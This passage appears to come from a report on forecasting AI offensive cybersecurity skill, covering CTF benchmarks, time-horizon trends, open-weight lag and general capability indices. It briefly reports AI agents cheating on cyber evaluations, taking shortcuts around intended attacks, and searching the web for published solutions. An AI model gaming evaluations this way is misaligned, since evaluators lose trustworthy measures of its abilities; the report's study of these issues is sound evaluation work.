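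The results differ sharply, but the later study used newer models and had them do the work themselves instead of advising a person. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would have shown how much each change contributed. Opus 4.1 scored only 38% on Cybench as an agent, which is some evidence that the newer models mattered.

The second study also included no novices. RAND infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results. This is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but nobody has tested it on a group like the one in the trial. In at least one case, an agent's result also came partly from progress that a different model had already made on the target.

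Human trials are also slow, which makes them less useful for forecasting. RAND published the first study on 28 May 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and every model in it dated from August 2025 or earlier. Its finding that chatbots gave limited help was probably right for the period it covered, but it was already out of date as a guide to what a novice could do in May 2026, as RAND said four weeks later.

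### What a flag does not prove

Every CTF challenge contains a flaw that the organizers planted, and Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution to every Cybench task to make sure it could be solved. An agent that has failed for an hour can safely keep looking, because there is something to find. Someone searching real software can't be sure of finding a flaw, and most of the code they read will contain nothing useful.

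CTFs also have an unusually clear goal, since retrieving the flag shows that the attempt worked. A suspected flaw in real software may be harmless, and someone has to check. A model could therefore do very well at CTFs and still produce mostly false alarms when searching a large program.

Contestants also publish solutions after a competition, and these can end up in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues describe a clear warning sign from another benchmark, built from contests run at New York University. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

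Contamination was probably a minor problem for Cybench at first. Nearly half of its tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data of most of the original eight models ended, and those models succeeded almost entirely on these newer tasks. The release dates stopped preventing contamination as developers trained new models on more recent data. The tasks had also been public since August 2024, so the models that reached the ceiling in 2026 could have seen them in training unless their developers filtered them out.

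New competitions help test for memorization, because their puzzles did not exist when the models were trained. Anthropic has entered Claude in seven of them. In PicoCTF in March 2025, Claude finished 297th of 10,460 teams. The contest is aimed at high-school students, and more than a third of the teams solved nothing, so the result was only respectable. It is consistent with Claude's performance on Cybench at the time, when it could solve roughly a third of the tasks. Together with the 73% score on AISI's expert tier, the result makes it unlikely that memorization explains most of the rise in scores, although memorization could explain some of the last few points.

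Automatic scoring checks only for the flag, not how the agent got it. If an agent finds a shortcut around the intended attack, its score overstates the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Nobody defends the target in an ordinary CTF challenge. In February 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a competition qualifier where student teams protected networks from human attackers for eight hours. Claude came tenth of 28, though the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams. This tested Claude as a defender, and there are almost no comparable public results for an AI attacker facing a skilled defender. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, but warn that such tests will cost much more and depend on how good the defenders are.

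Most of these weaknesses make CTF scores overstate real-world skill, which would lead a forecaster to expect that skill too early. Saturation has the opposite effect, because a model with the top score may be far better than the score can show. On Anthropic's corrected figures, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, yet Mythos Preview was far better at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits. February results from Anthropic's wider collection of CTF challenges had hinted at this difference, as Opus 4.6 solved all 13 web tasks and all six reverse-engineering tasks but only five of the seven exploitation tasks.

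Scores close to the maximum also confused the public debate. Epoch AI found that these scores were one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. The difference in the two models' ability to write exploits became clear only after researchers released harder tests.

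## Measuring cyber skill in hours of expert work

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Unlike a percentage score, it has no built-in maximum. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method in 2025 for software engineering, and others soon applied it to security. Their estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from under five months to nearly ten. At the two growth rates AISI had estimated by February 2026, models would have reached 12-hour tasks in late 2027 or in 2029. By May 2026, two models were already solving nearly all the tasks of about that length in AISI's test suite.

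### From timed tasks to a doubling time

The method needs tasks of very different lengths, from seconds to many hours. Testers time experts on each one, or estimate the time where that would cost too much. They then run a model on the same tasks and note which ones it completes. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but there are plenty of exceptions. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

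The next step is to fit a curve to these successes and failures. The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed so that they could compare students who had answered different questions. Sean Peters, a software engineer who applied METR's method to security in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), gives it in this form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

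Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. METR's idea was to let human time stand in for difficulty, on a logarithmic scale. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the formula becomes:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Suppose *h* is one hour and *a* is 0.7. The model then has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, about 80% on a 15-minute task and about 20% on a four-hour task, so its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. Because of the logarithm, only ratios of task length matter, so going from five minutes to ten counts as much as going from five hours to ten.

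People often mistake an agent's horizon for the time it can work unattended. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, distinguishes the two. An agent with a three-hour horizon might need only a few minutes to finish a task that takes an expert three hours, or it might run all night and fail.

Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

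*h*(*d*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*d*/*T*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *d* is the number of months since then and *T* is the doubling time. To find how long it should take to reach some longer horizon *h*₁, a forecaster rearranges this to *d* = *T* × log₂(*h*₁/*h*₀).

There is a simple argument for expecting horizons to grow exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats a task as *n* independent steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *ε*, so a model completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Setting this equal to the required success rate *q* gives a horizon of roughly ln(1/*q*)/*ε* steps. With a 1% error rate, a model can manage about 22 steps at 80% reliability, and halving the error rate doubles that. Error rates tend to fall as a power of the computing power used in training, which has grown exponentially, so error rates should fall exponentially and horizons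 should rise exponentially.

On this account, the 80% horizon is always a little under a third of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace. Consistent with this, AISI's November 2025 estimate gave a doubling time of eight months at both levels. But the independence assumption is crude. An agent can notice a mistake and go back, and a better agent may do this more often, which would make horizons grow faster than the error rate alone implies.

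### What three studies found

Peters paid for his July 2025 study himself and describes it as a rough research note. He combined five benchmarks, which contained 552 tasks in total. About two-thirds were short terminal commands that take an expert between one second and four minutes. The rest were CTF challenges: 100 for beginners, 50 from a university competition and the 40 in Cybench. He tested nine models, from GPT-2 (2019) to the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fitted the trend to the seven he considered state of the art at release.

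The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, roughly a tenth of the horizon METR had reported for software tasks. The horizon had doubled about every five months.

The data behind the trend is thin. It includes no model between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, partly because some of the models Peters wanted to test, including GPT-4, were no longer publicly available. He gave GPT-2 and an early GPT-3 model a score of zero on every CTF challenge without running them. Each model had one attempt per task, and the small o4-mini scored slightly higher than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters thinks was probably noise. Models also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access.

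Only the Cybench tasks had human completion times from real competitions. Peters estimated the times for nearly all the others himself, with help from an AI model on the longer ones. In a follow-up post later in 2025, he said he and Jack Payne planned to extend the study with several runs per task and time estimates from a paid security expert. They also planned to add tasks built on real vulnerabilities, because all his longer tasks had been competition puzzles.

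In 2026 the safety research firm Lyptus Research published a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, reached a 50% horizon of about three hours, compared with 30 seconds for GPT-2.

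AISI calculates time horizons from its narrow suite, a set of self-contained tasks grouped into four tiers of difficulty. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived.

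| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Mostly his own estimates | Ten professionals took part | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success rate used | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Horizon | 6 minutes, best models of mid-2025 | About 3 hours, best models of February 2026 | 16 minutes, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
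| Doubling time | About 5 months | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 8 months, later 4.7 |

The recent doubling times are similar, but the horizons differ widely. Extending Lyptus's recent trend back from February 2026 gives a horizon of about 70 minutes for June 2025, when Peters measured six minutes. Since both figures are for the same month, the difference must come from the tests. Peters suspects that his human times were too short, because he anchored them to first solve times from international competitions. His cap of 25 tool calls may also have stopped models that would have succeeded with more calls.

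AISI's figure is nearer to Lyptus's. If the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Lyptus's trend gives a little under two hours for the best models of that month. AISI later described Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier, which could explain much of the remaining difference.

Two forecasters who agree completely about the pace of progress could still give dates 20 months apart if their starting horizons differ twelvefold, because that gap amounts to about 3.6 doublings at Lyptus's recent rate. The meaning of "week" can also add months. Peters wrote that his six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. At exactly five months per doubling, it would take about four and a half years to reach a calendar week of 168 hours and about three years and seven months to reach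 a 40-hour working week.

### Sixteen minutes to twelve hours

AISI gives Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. This means that in AISI's set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about five and a half times to reach it.

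The horizon would reach 12 hours in 44 months, in May 2029, if it doubles every eight months, or in 26 months, in November 2027, if it doubles every 4.7 months. By April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it should have reached 28 minutes at the slower rate and about 40 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, each eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, completed five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI writes that both models "substantially exceeded" its trends and that nobody can yet tell whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

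UK AISI doesn't present its curve as a forecast, but outsiders had little else to extrapolate from. Its public trends report gave a doubling time of eight months "in some areas". AISI estimated a faster 4.7 months internally in February but didn't publish that figure until May, after two models had outpaced it. The revision alone had made the implied date for 12-hour tasks 18 months earlier.

The faster trend would have given the right month only if the combined errors came to a factor of about 18, or 4.2 doublings. The method's known weaknesses can account for part of this factor.

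Sonnet 4.5 is a low starting point because it was not the best model of its time at security. If the best model's horizon was 32 minutes, the 12-hour date moves one doubling time earlier, to the middle of 2027. The fit uses few models, but when AISI left out any one of them, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even at 4.1 months, the trend starting from Sonnet 4.5 reaches 12 hours in August 2027.

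The human times could also be wrong. If every estimate were double the true time, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because it distorts the trend for the newest models. AISI has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks. If those tasks take experts half as long as AISI estimates, the models have progressed by one doubling less than they appear to have.

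Human time may also be a poor guide to what AI systems find difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 of METR's software tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

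Nobody has published the same analysis for security tasks. If they behave the same way, a model with a 16-minute horizon is most of the way across the flat stretch, and its next doubling should take little improvement in the model. Horizons would also rise quickly as models crossed the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards. This could explain some of the acceleration between AISI's two estimates, since Sonnet 4.5's horizon was in that range. But it can't explain the jump to tasks of eight hours or more, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises normally with task length.

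Three separate twofold errors would account for three of the 4.2 doublings and leave a factor of a little over two unexplained. Even this partial explanation requires all three errors to be present and to point in the same direction, so Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 most likely did improve faster than the trend. We don't know how much faster, because the suite has no tasks longer than 12 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon would get nearly the same results as one with a 100-hour horizon.

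Six tasks are also a small sample. If AISI had drawn them at random from all security tasks of that length, the 95% confidence interval for a model that solved all six would extend down to a success rate of 54%. The models' results on shorter tasks make a rate that low unlikely, but six tasks alone do not establish an 80% horizon of 12 hours.

The longest task that anyone has prepared and timed sets a ceiling on time horizons, so researchers have to decide what to do with models that reach it. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This keeps estimates that the tasks can't support out of the trend, but it also removes the models that would show whether the trend still holds. AISI has since turned to harder cyber ranges, and two OpenAI models solved its hardest one in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve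 Zero Energy* (2026).

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks without using human completion times. Its method is inspired by item response theory, and 400 points on its scale mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. This avoids the errors that come from timing people or guessing how long they would take, but most readers won't understand the units. Peters argues for hours because a policymaker can immediately understand that a model completes a six-minute attack task half the time, and can ask when the six minutes will become an hour or a day.

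### How much more tokens buy

A model's horizon also depends on how many tokens the testers allow. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, as much as ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate.

AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would do better with more.

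AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A fixed token cap therefore shortens the newest models' horizons by the largest factor, which makes the measured doubling time longer than it would be for someone willing to pay for more tokens. The Lyptus researchers also think they are still underestimating the rate of progress.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on the budget used to measure the starting horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon in February 2026 was 3.1 hours with the smaller budget and 10.5 hours with the larger one. AISI estimates that the range "The Last Ones" takes 20 hours, which Lyptus's trend reaches in May 2027 from the first figure and in July 2026 from the second. Mythos Preview passed 50% on that range in May 2026, completing it in six of ten attempts, so the forecast would have been a year late using the smaller budget and two months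 late using the larger one.

Some of that accuracy is luck, because a cyber range is a different kind of test from the tasks in Lyptus's study, the 20 hours is an estimate, and six successes in ten attempts is a rough measurement. The comparison still suggests that forecasters should start from the token budget a determined user would choose. An attacker is unlikely to stop at 2 million tokens, since much larger budgets are cheap.

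Larger token budgets cannot explain why the trend in AISI's narrow suite failed, however, because Mythos Preview beat the trend with the token cap in place. The best models improved faster than the trend even at a fixed budget, and that budget already understated what they could do.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI estimates how long it takes for a skill shown by a closed model to appear in an open-weight model, which people can download. It finds the earlier closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one and compares their release dates. In July 2026 it ran models on 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and the usual 2.5-million-token cap.

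GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

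Other estimates of the lag are fairly similar. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, on which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The token budget also affects the lag less than it affects the horizon. When AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

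A forecaster can convert a lag from months into hours. If open-weight models are *L* months behind the frontier and the horizon doubles every *T* months, their horizon is 2^(−*L*/*T*) times the frontier's. With AISI's lag and its 4.7-month doubling time, the open-weight horizon is between 36% and 55% of the frontier's. With Lyptus's figures it is half, because the lag and the recent doubling time are both 5.7 months.

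This conversion fails when the most capable models improve suddenly. The models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so in July open-weight developers had not yet shown they could repeat the spring's improvement. AISI said its estimate could not predict whether they would.

Comparing models by price also changes the apparent lag. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI compares models at equal tokens, but for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, someone could run about 45 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That could shorten the effective lag for work such as searching private copies of code. Extra attempts would help less with long attacks if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, as GLM-5.2 tended to on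 "The Last Ones".

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 with its weights following in November, was the first open-weight model to reach the level of the new closed models on AISI's ranges. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the older ones, and that the lag had "broadly held". November is the start of the window in which Cheng and colleagues had expected "Mythos-level models" to become widely available. However, matching Mythos 5 on ranges does not prove equal skill at writing exploits, as the uneven results of the earlier Kimi K3 suggest.

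The lag has so far been a better basis for forecasts than the doubling time. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. Counted from Mythos 5's release, that gives a window from October 2026 to January 2027, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was released within it. In this case, a forecaster could have predicted when a skill would spread much more accurately than when it would first appear.

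## Whether general coding ability predicts cyber skill

If security skill is a by-product of coding skill, coding benchmarks alone should have been enough to predict roughly when it would arrive. They would have given about the right speed of progress, but forecasts based on general progress predicted that the security milestones of early 2026 would come ten months to nearly a year and a half later than they did.

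### Software and security horizons

AISI calculated from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Its own estimate of the doubling time for security tasks over about the same period was 4.7 months. Both figures use an 80% success rate, although the two organizations tested slightly different sets of models. At these rates, the software horizon would grow about 19-fold over 18 months and the security horizon about 14-fold.

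In late 2025, the software trend would have predicted security skill better than the security trend. AISI estimated at the time that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, which puts 12-hour tasks in May 2029. METR's software rate gives August 2027 from the same starting point. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the software doubling time nearer 3.5 months for recent models, which gives May 2027. Using the software trend would therefore have reduced the error by up to two years, but the forecast would still have been more than a year late, because Mythos Preview completed tasks of that length in April 2026.

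Similar rates of improvement in coding and cyber skill don't prove that one drives the other, since more computing power and better training methods could raise both. A stricter test is whether a model that beats the trend in one skill also beats it in the other. Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's security trend, but adding it to METR's data shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This suggests that it beat the software trend by less, although a single new model has a limited effect on a fitted trend.

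A forecaster also can't infer the starting level from the speed of progress. Peters measured a security horizon about a tenth as long as METR's software horizon. At AISI's rate, a security horizon takes more than 15 months to grow tenfold, so a forecaster needs at least a few security results to set the starting level.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, including Cybench, AISI's CTF tiers and ranges, OpenAI's internal tests and several newer tests of exploit development. Only one benchmark, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can have a score without taking every test. If every model gets sixteen attempts at a benchmark, the method treats that benchmark as an easier one.

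Some benchmarks include tasks that may be impossible, so even a perfect model might score below 100%. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and its creators estimate that 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack it requires. Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

Scores on the combined index had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its height above that line divided by the line's slope. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Someone extending the line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

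Nobody could have made exactly this forecast beforehand. Epoch AI published the index in June 2026, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out after the model. In March 2026, an index of this kind would have relied more on tests like Cybench, where Opus 4.6 already scored close to the maximum.

Some of the argument about Mythos Preview arose because people were comparing different versions of it. Some evaluators had tested an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. The version that Anthropic gave to partner organizations on 7 April was much stronger. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first result, while the newer checkpoint succeeded in six. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second AISI range, "Cooling Tower",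 which it did in three of ten attempts.

If the early checkpoint was about three months ahead of the trend, as GPT-5.5 was, the difference between the two checkpoints equaled about four months of ordinary progress. A forecaster who saw only the early results would have thought security skill was slightly ahead of the trend.

### Mythos Preview on the general trend

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index that combines benchmarks from many fields. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year.

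Outsiders couldn't run their own general tests on Mythos Preview because Anthropic restricted access to it. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, released in June and built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5, while a straight line fitted to the scores of record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 predicts 161.1 for its release date. That puts it only about a month ahead of the trend. Even if Mythos Preview had been just as capable in April, it would have been a little over three months ahead, less than half its lead on security tests. Both general leads are uncertain because the 90% interval for Fable 5's score extends about three months of progress in each direction.

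Anthropic's own version of the general index, which includes private benchmarks, shows a clearer break. The scores of Anthropic's models had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview scored above that line. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that steady progress plus a larger model can explain the result. Anthropic had learned to make good use of a model bigger than its Opus line, so Mythos Preview benefited from its size as well as from the passage of time. He adds that being able to build larger models again is itself a kind of break.

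Mowshowitz also describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's public scale. On that scale, Claude models had trailed OpenAI's until Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead, so Anthropic had sped up but the industry as a whole had not. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it was, but he prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, which probably shared its weaknesses on these tests.

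Epoch AI's scores fit Naam's account fairly well. In February, Opus 4.6 scored about one point below GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day. In June, Fable 5 scored just above GPT-5.5 Pro. The scores also suggest that size mattered. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored only one point higher than Opus 4.6. On the industry trend, the gain between those two Opus releases would have been nearly three points.

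The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If size caused the jump, a forecaster needed to know that a larger model was coming to predict it, and could expect the old rate of progress to resume afterwards. If the pace of progress had changed, extending the old trend would give increasingly inaccurate dates. Neither explains why Mythos Preview was so much further ahead in security than in general ability.

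### Forecasting Cybench from general ability

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) uses general progress to forecast scores on the security benchmark Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix.

Their method has two steps. The first predicts a model's general ability from its release date. As a measure of ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The ratings of the best models had risen in a nearly straight line:

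*z* = *cx* + *d*

where *x* is the release date and *z* is the rating. The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score *y*, using an S-curve that cannot go above 100%:

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*gz* + *h*)))

The researchers fitted the constants *c*, *d*, *g* and *h* to past results. This approach is useful because nearly every leading model has a rating, whereas far fewer have results on any particular agent benchmark.

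The method was tested on 38 models and six benchmarks by hiding the later results and predicting them from the earlier ones. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from the date. Replacing the ratings with a statistical summary of several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but some leading models lacked the scores this required.

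For each agent benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for models in their own simple scaffold and another for the best publicly reported set-ups. Scores depended heavily on the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold, but 62% in the best public one.

| Milestone | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best set-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
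| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in early February |
| Cybench score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% | 82% for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 | Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 | Opus 4.6 scored 93% in February 2026 (100% after Anthropic corrected its grading) |

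The coding forecast with the best setup was only about a month early. It predicted a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, and Mythos Preview passed that score in April. For Cybench, the same method predicted a date ten months too late. The real date was two months before the start of the forecast's 95% interval, which ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the then-new reasoning models might make progress faster than they predicted. Faster progress can't fully explain the error, because it should have made their coding forecast too late as well. Another likely cause is that few people had tried to maximize Cybench scores by early 2025. The forecast for the best set-ups was therefore only 11 points above the one for a simple scaffold, compared with 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. The S-curve also suits Cybench poorly because the benchmark has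 so few very hard tasks. Anthropic's deliberate work on Sonnet 4.5's security skills may have added to the error.

The check on past data was also easier than the real forecast because it used tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions rather than agent tasks, and some test periods were only two months long.

Pimpale and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues, who found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. This is good reason to expect general ability to predict many skills, but with a fifth of the variation unexplained, a model could still be unusually good at exploits for its general ability.

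### Choosing which trend to extend

The forecast also depends on the shape of the general trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, including METR's software horizon, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

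Several upward-bending curves predicted the data nearly as well, so a forecaster can't tell from these results whether progress has settled at a faster, steady rate or is still accelerating.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can use those checks in training. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not speed up. A computer can also often check whether an exploit works, which may be one reason security kept pace with coding.

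In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) use features of a coding task, such as its problem description, code and tests, to predict whether an agent will solve it, without first running any agent on that task. If the method also worked for security, it could estimate the difficulty of security tasks that no model has solved yet.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, a test that has become too easy. An AI judge compares records of two models' work and predicts which model is more capable. The predictions were strongest in coding and security, so the method might have distinguished Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. Those two models tied at 100% on Cybench after Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's original score of 93%. But the security results go back only to late 2025. On older data from other fields, judges that predated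 reasoning models underestimated them, so the method may fail when developers change how they train models.

### SWE-bench as a warning sign

Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. An increase that large would be hard to predict from a 13-point gain on a coding test.

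The coding gain was larger than it first appears, since Mythos Preview failed less than a third as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Its ratio of successes to failures was 3.7 times as high. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, the score rose from 53.4% to 77.8%, making the same ratio 3.1 times as high. These results showed a large improvement in coding, but nobody had a tested way to convert it into a success rate for exploits.

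Anthropic also published Mythos Preview's SWE-bench score and exploit results on the same day, so a forecaster using SWE-bench for advance warning would have had to predict the score and then work out what it implied for security.

Models with similar scores on Epoch AI's general index can also differ greatly in exploit development. Opus 5 scored 161.6 and Fable 5 scored 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. But Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, is far better than Opus 5 at writing Firefox exploits.

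By then, SWE-bench Verified was also a questionable measure of coding. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Memorization probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's gain, though. Anthropic filtered out problems that its models might have memorized, and *Section 6*, another page of the online summary, reports that the improvement remained however strict the filter was. The large gain on SWE-bench Pro also suggests a real improvement.

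Even when memorization isn't a factor, agents with similar scores on familiar coding tests can perform very differently on an unfamiliar task. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares six agents that scored close together on SWE-bench Verified and two other common coding tests. When the agents had to write programs in Shakespeare, a novelty language whose code resembles a play, their scores ranged from 2.5% to 100%. These results don't show which agent would be best at security.

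### When the pace changes

Extending any of these trends assumes that progress continues at the same pace, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reason to doubt. After eleven weeks of work with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

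Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the general index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to forecasting when any company will reach a given level.

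Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

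METR's data included unreleased models, which change how the trend looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. A larger model and a faster pace may therefore both have contributed to the gains.

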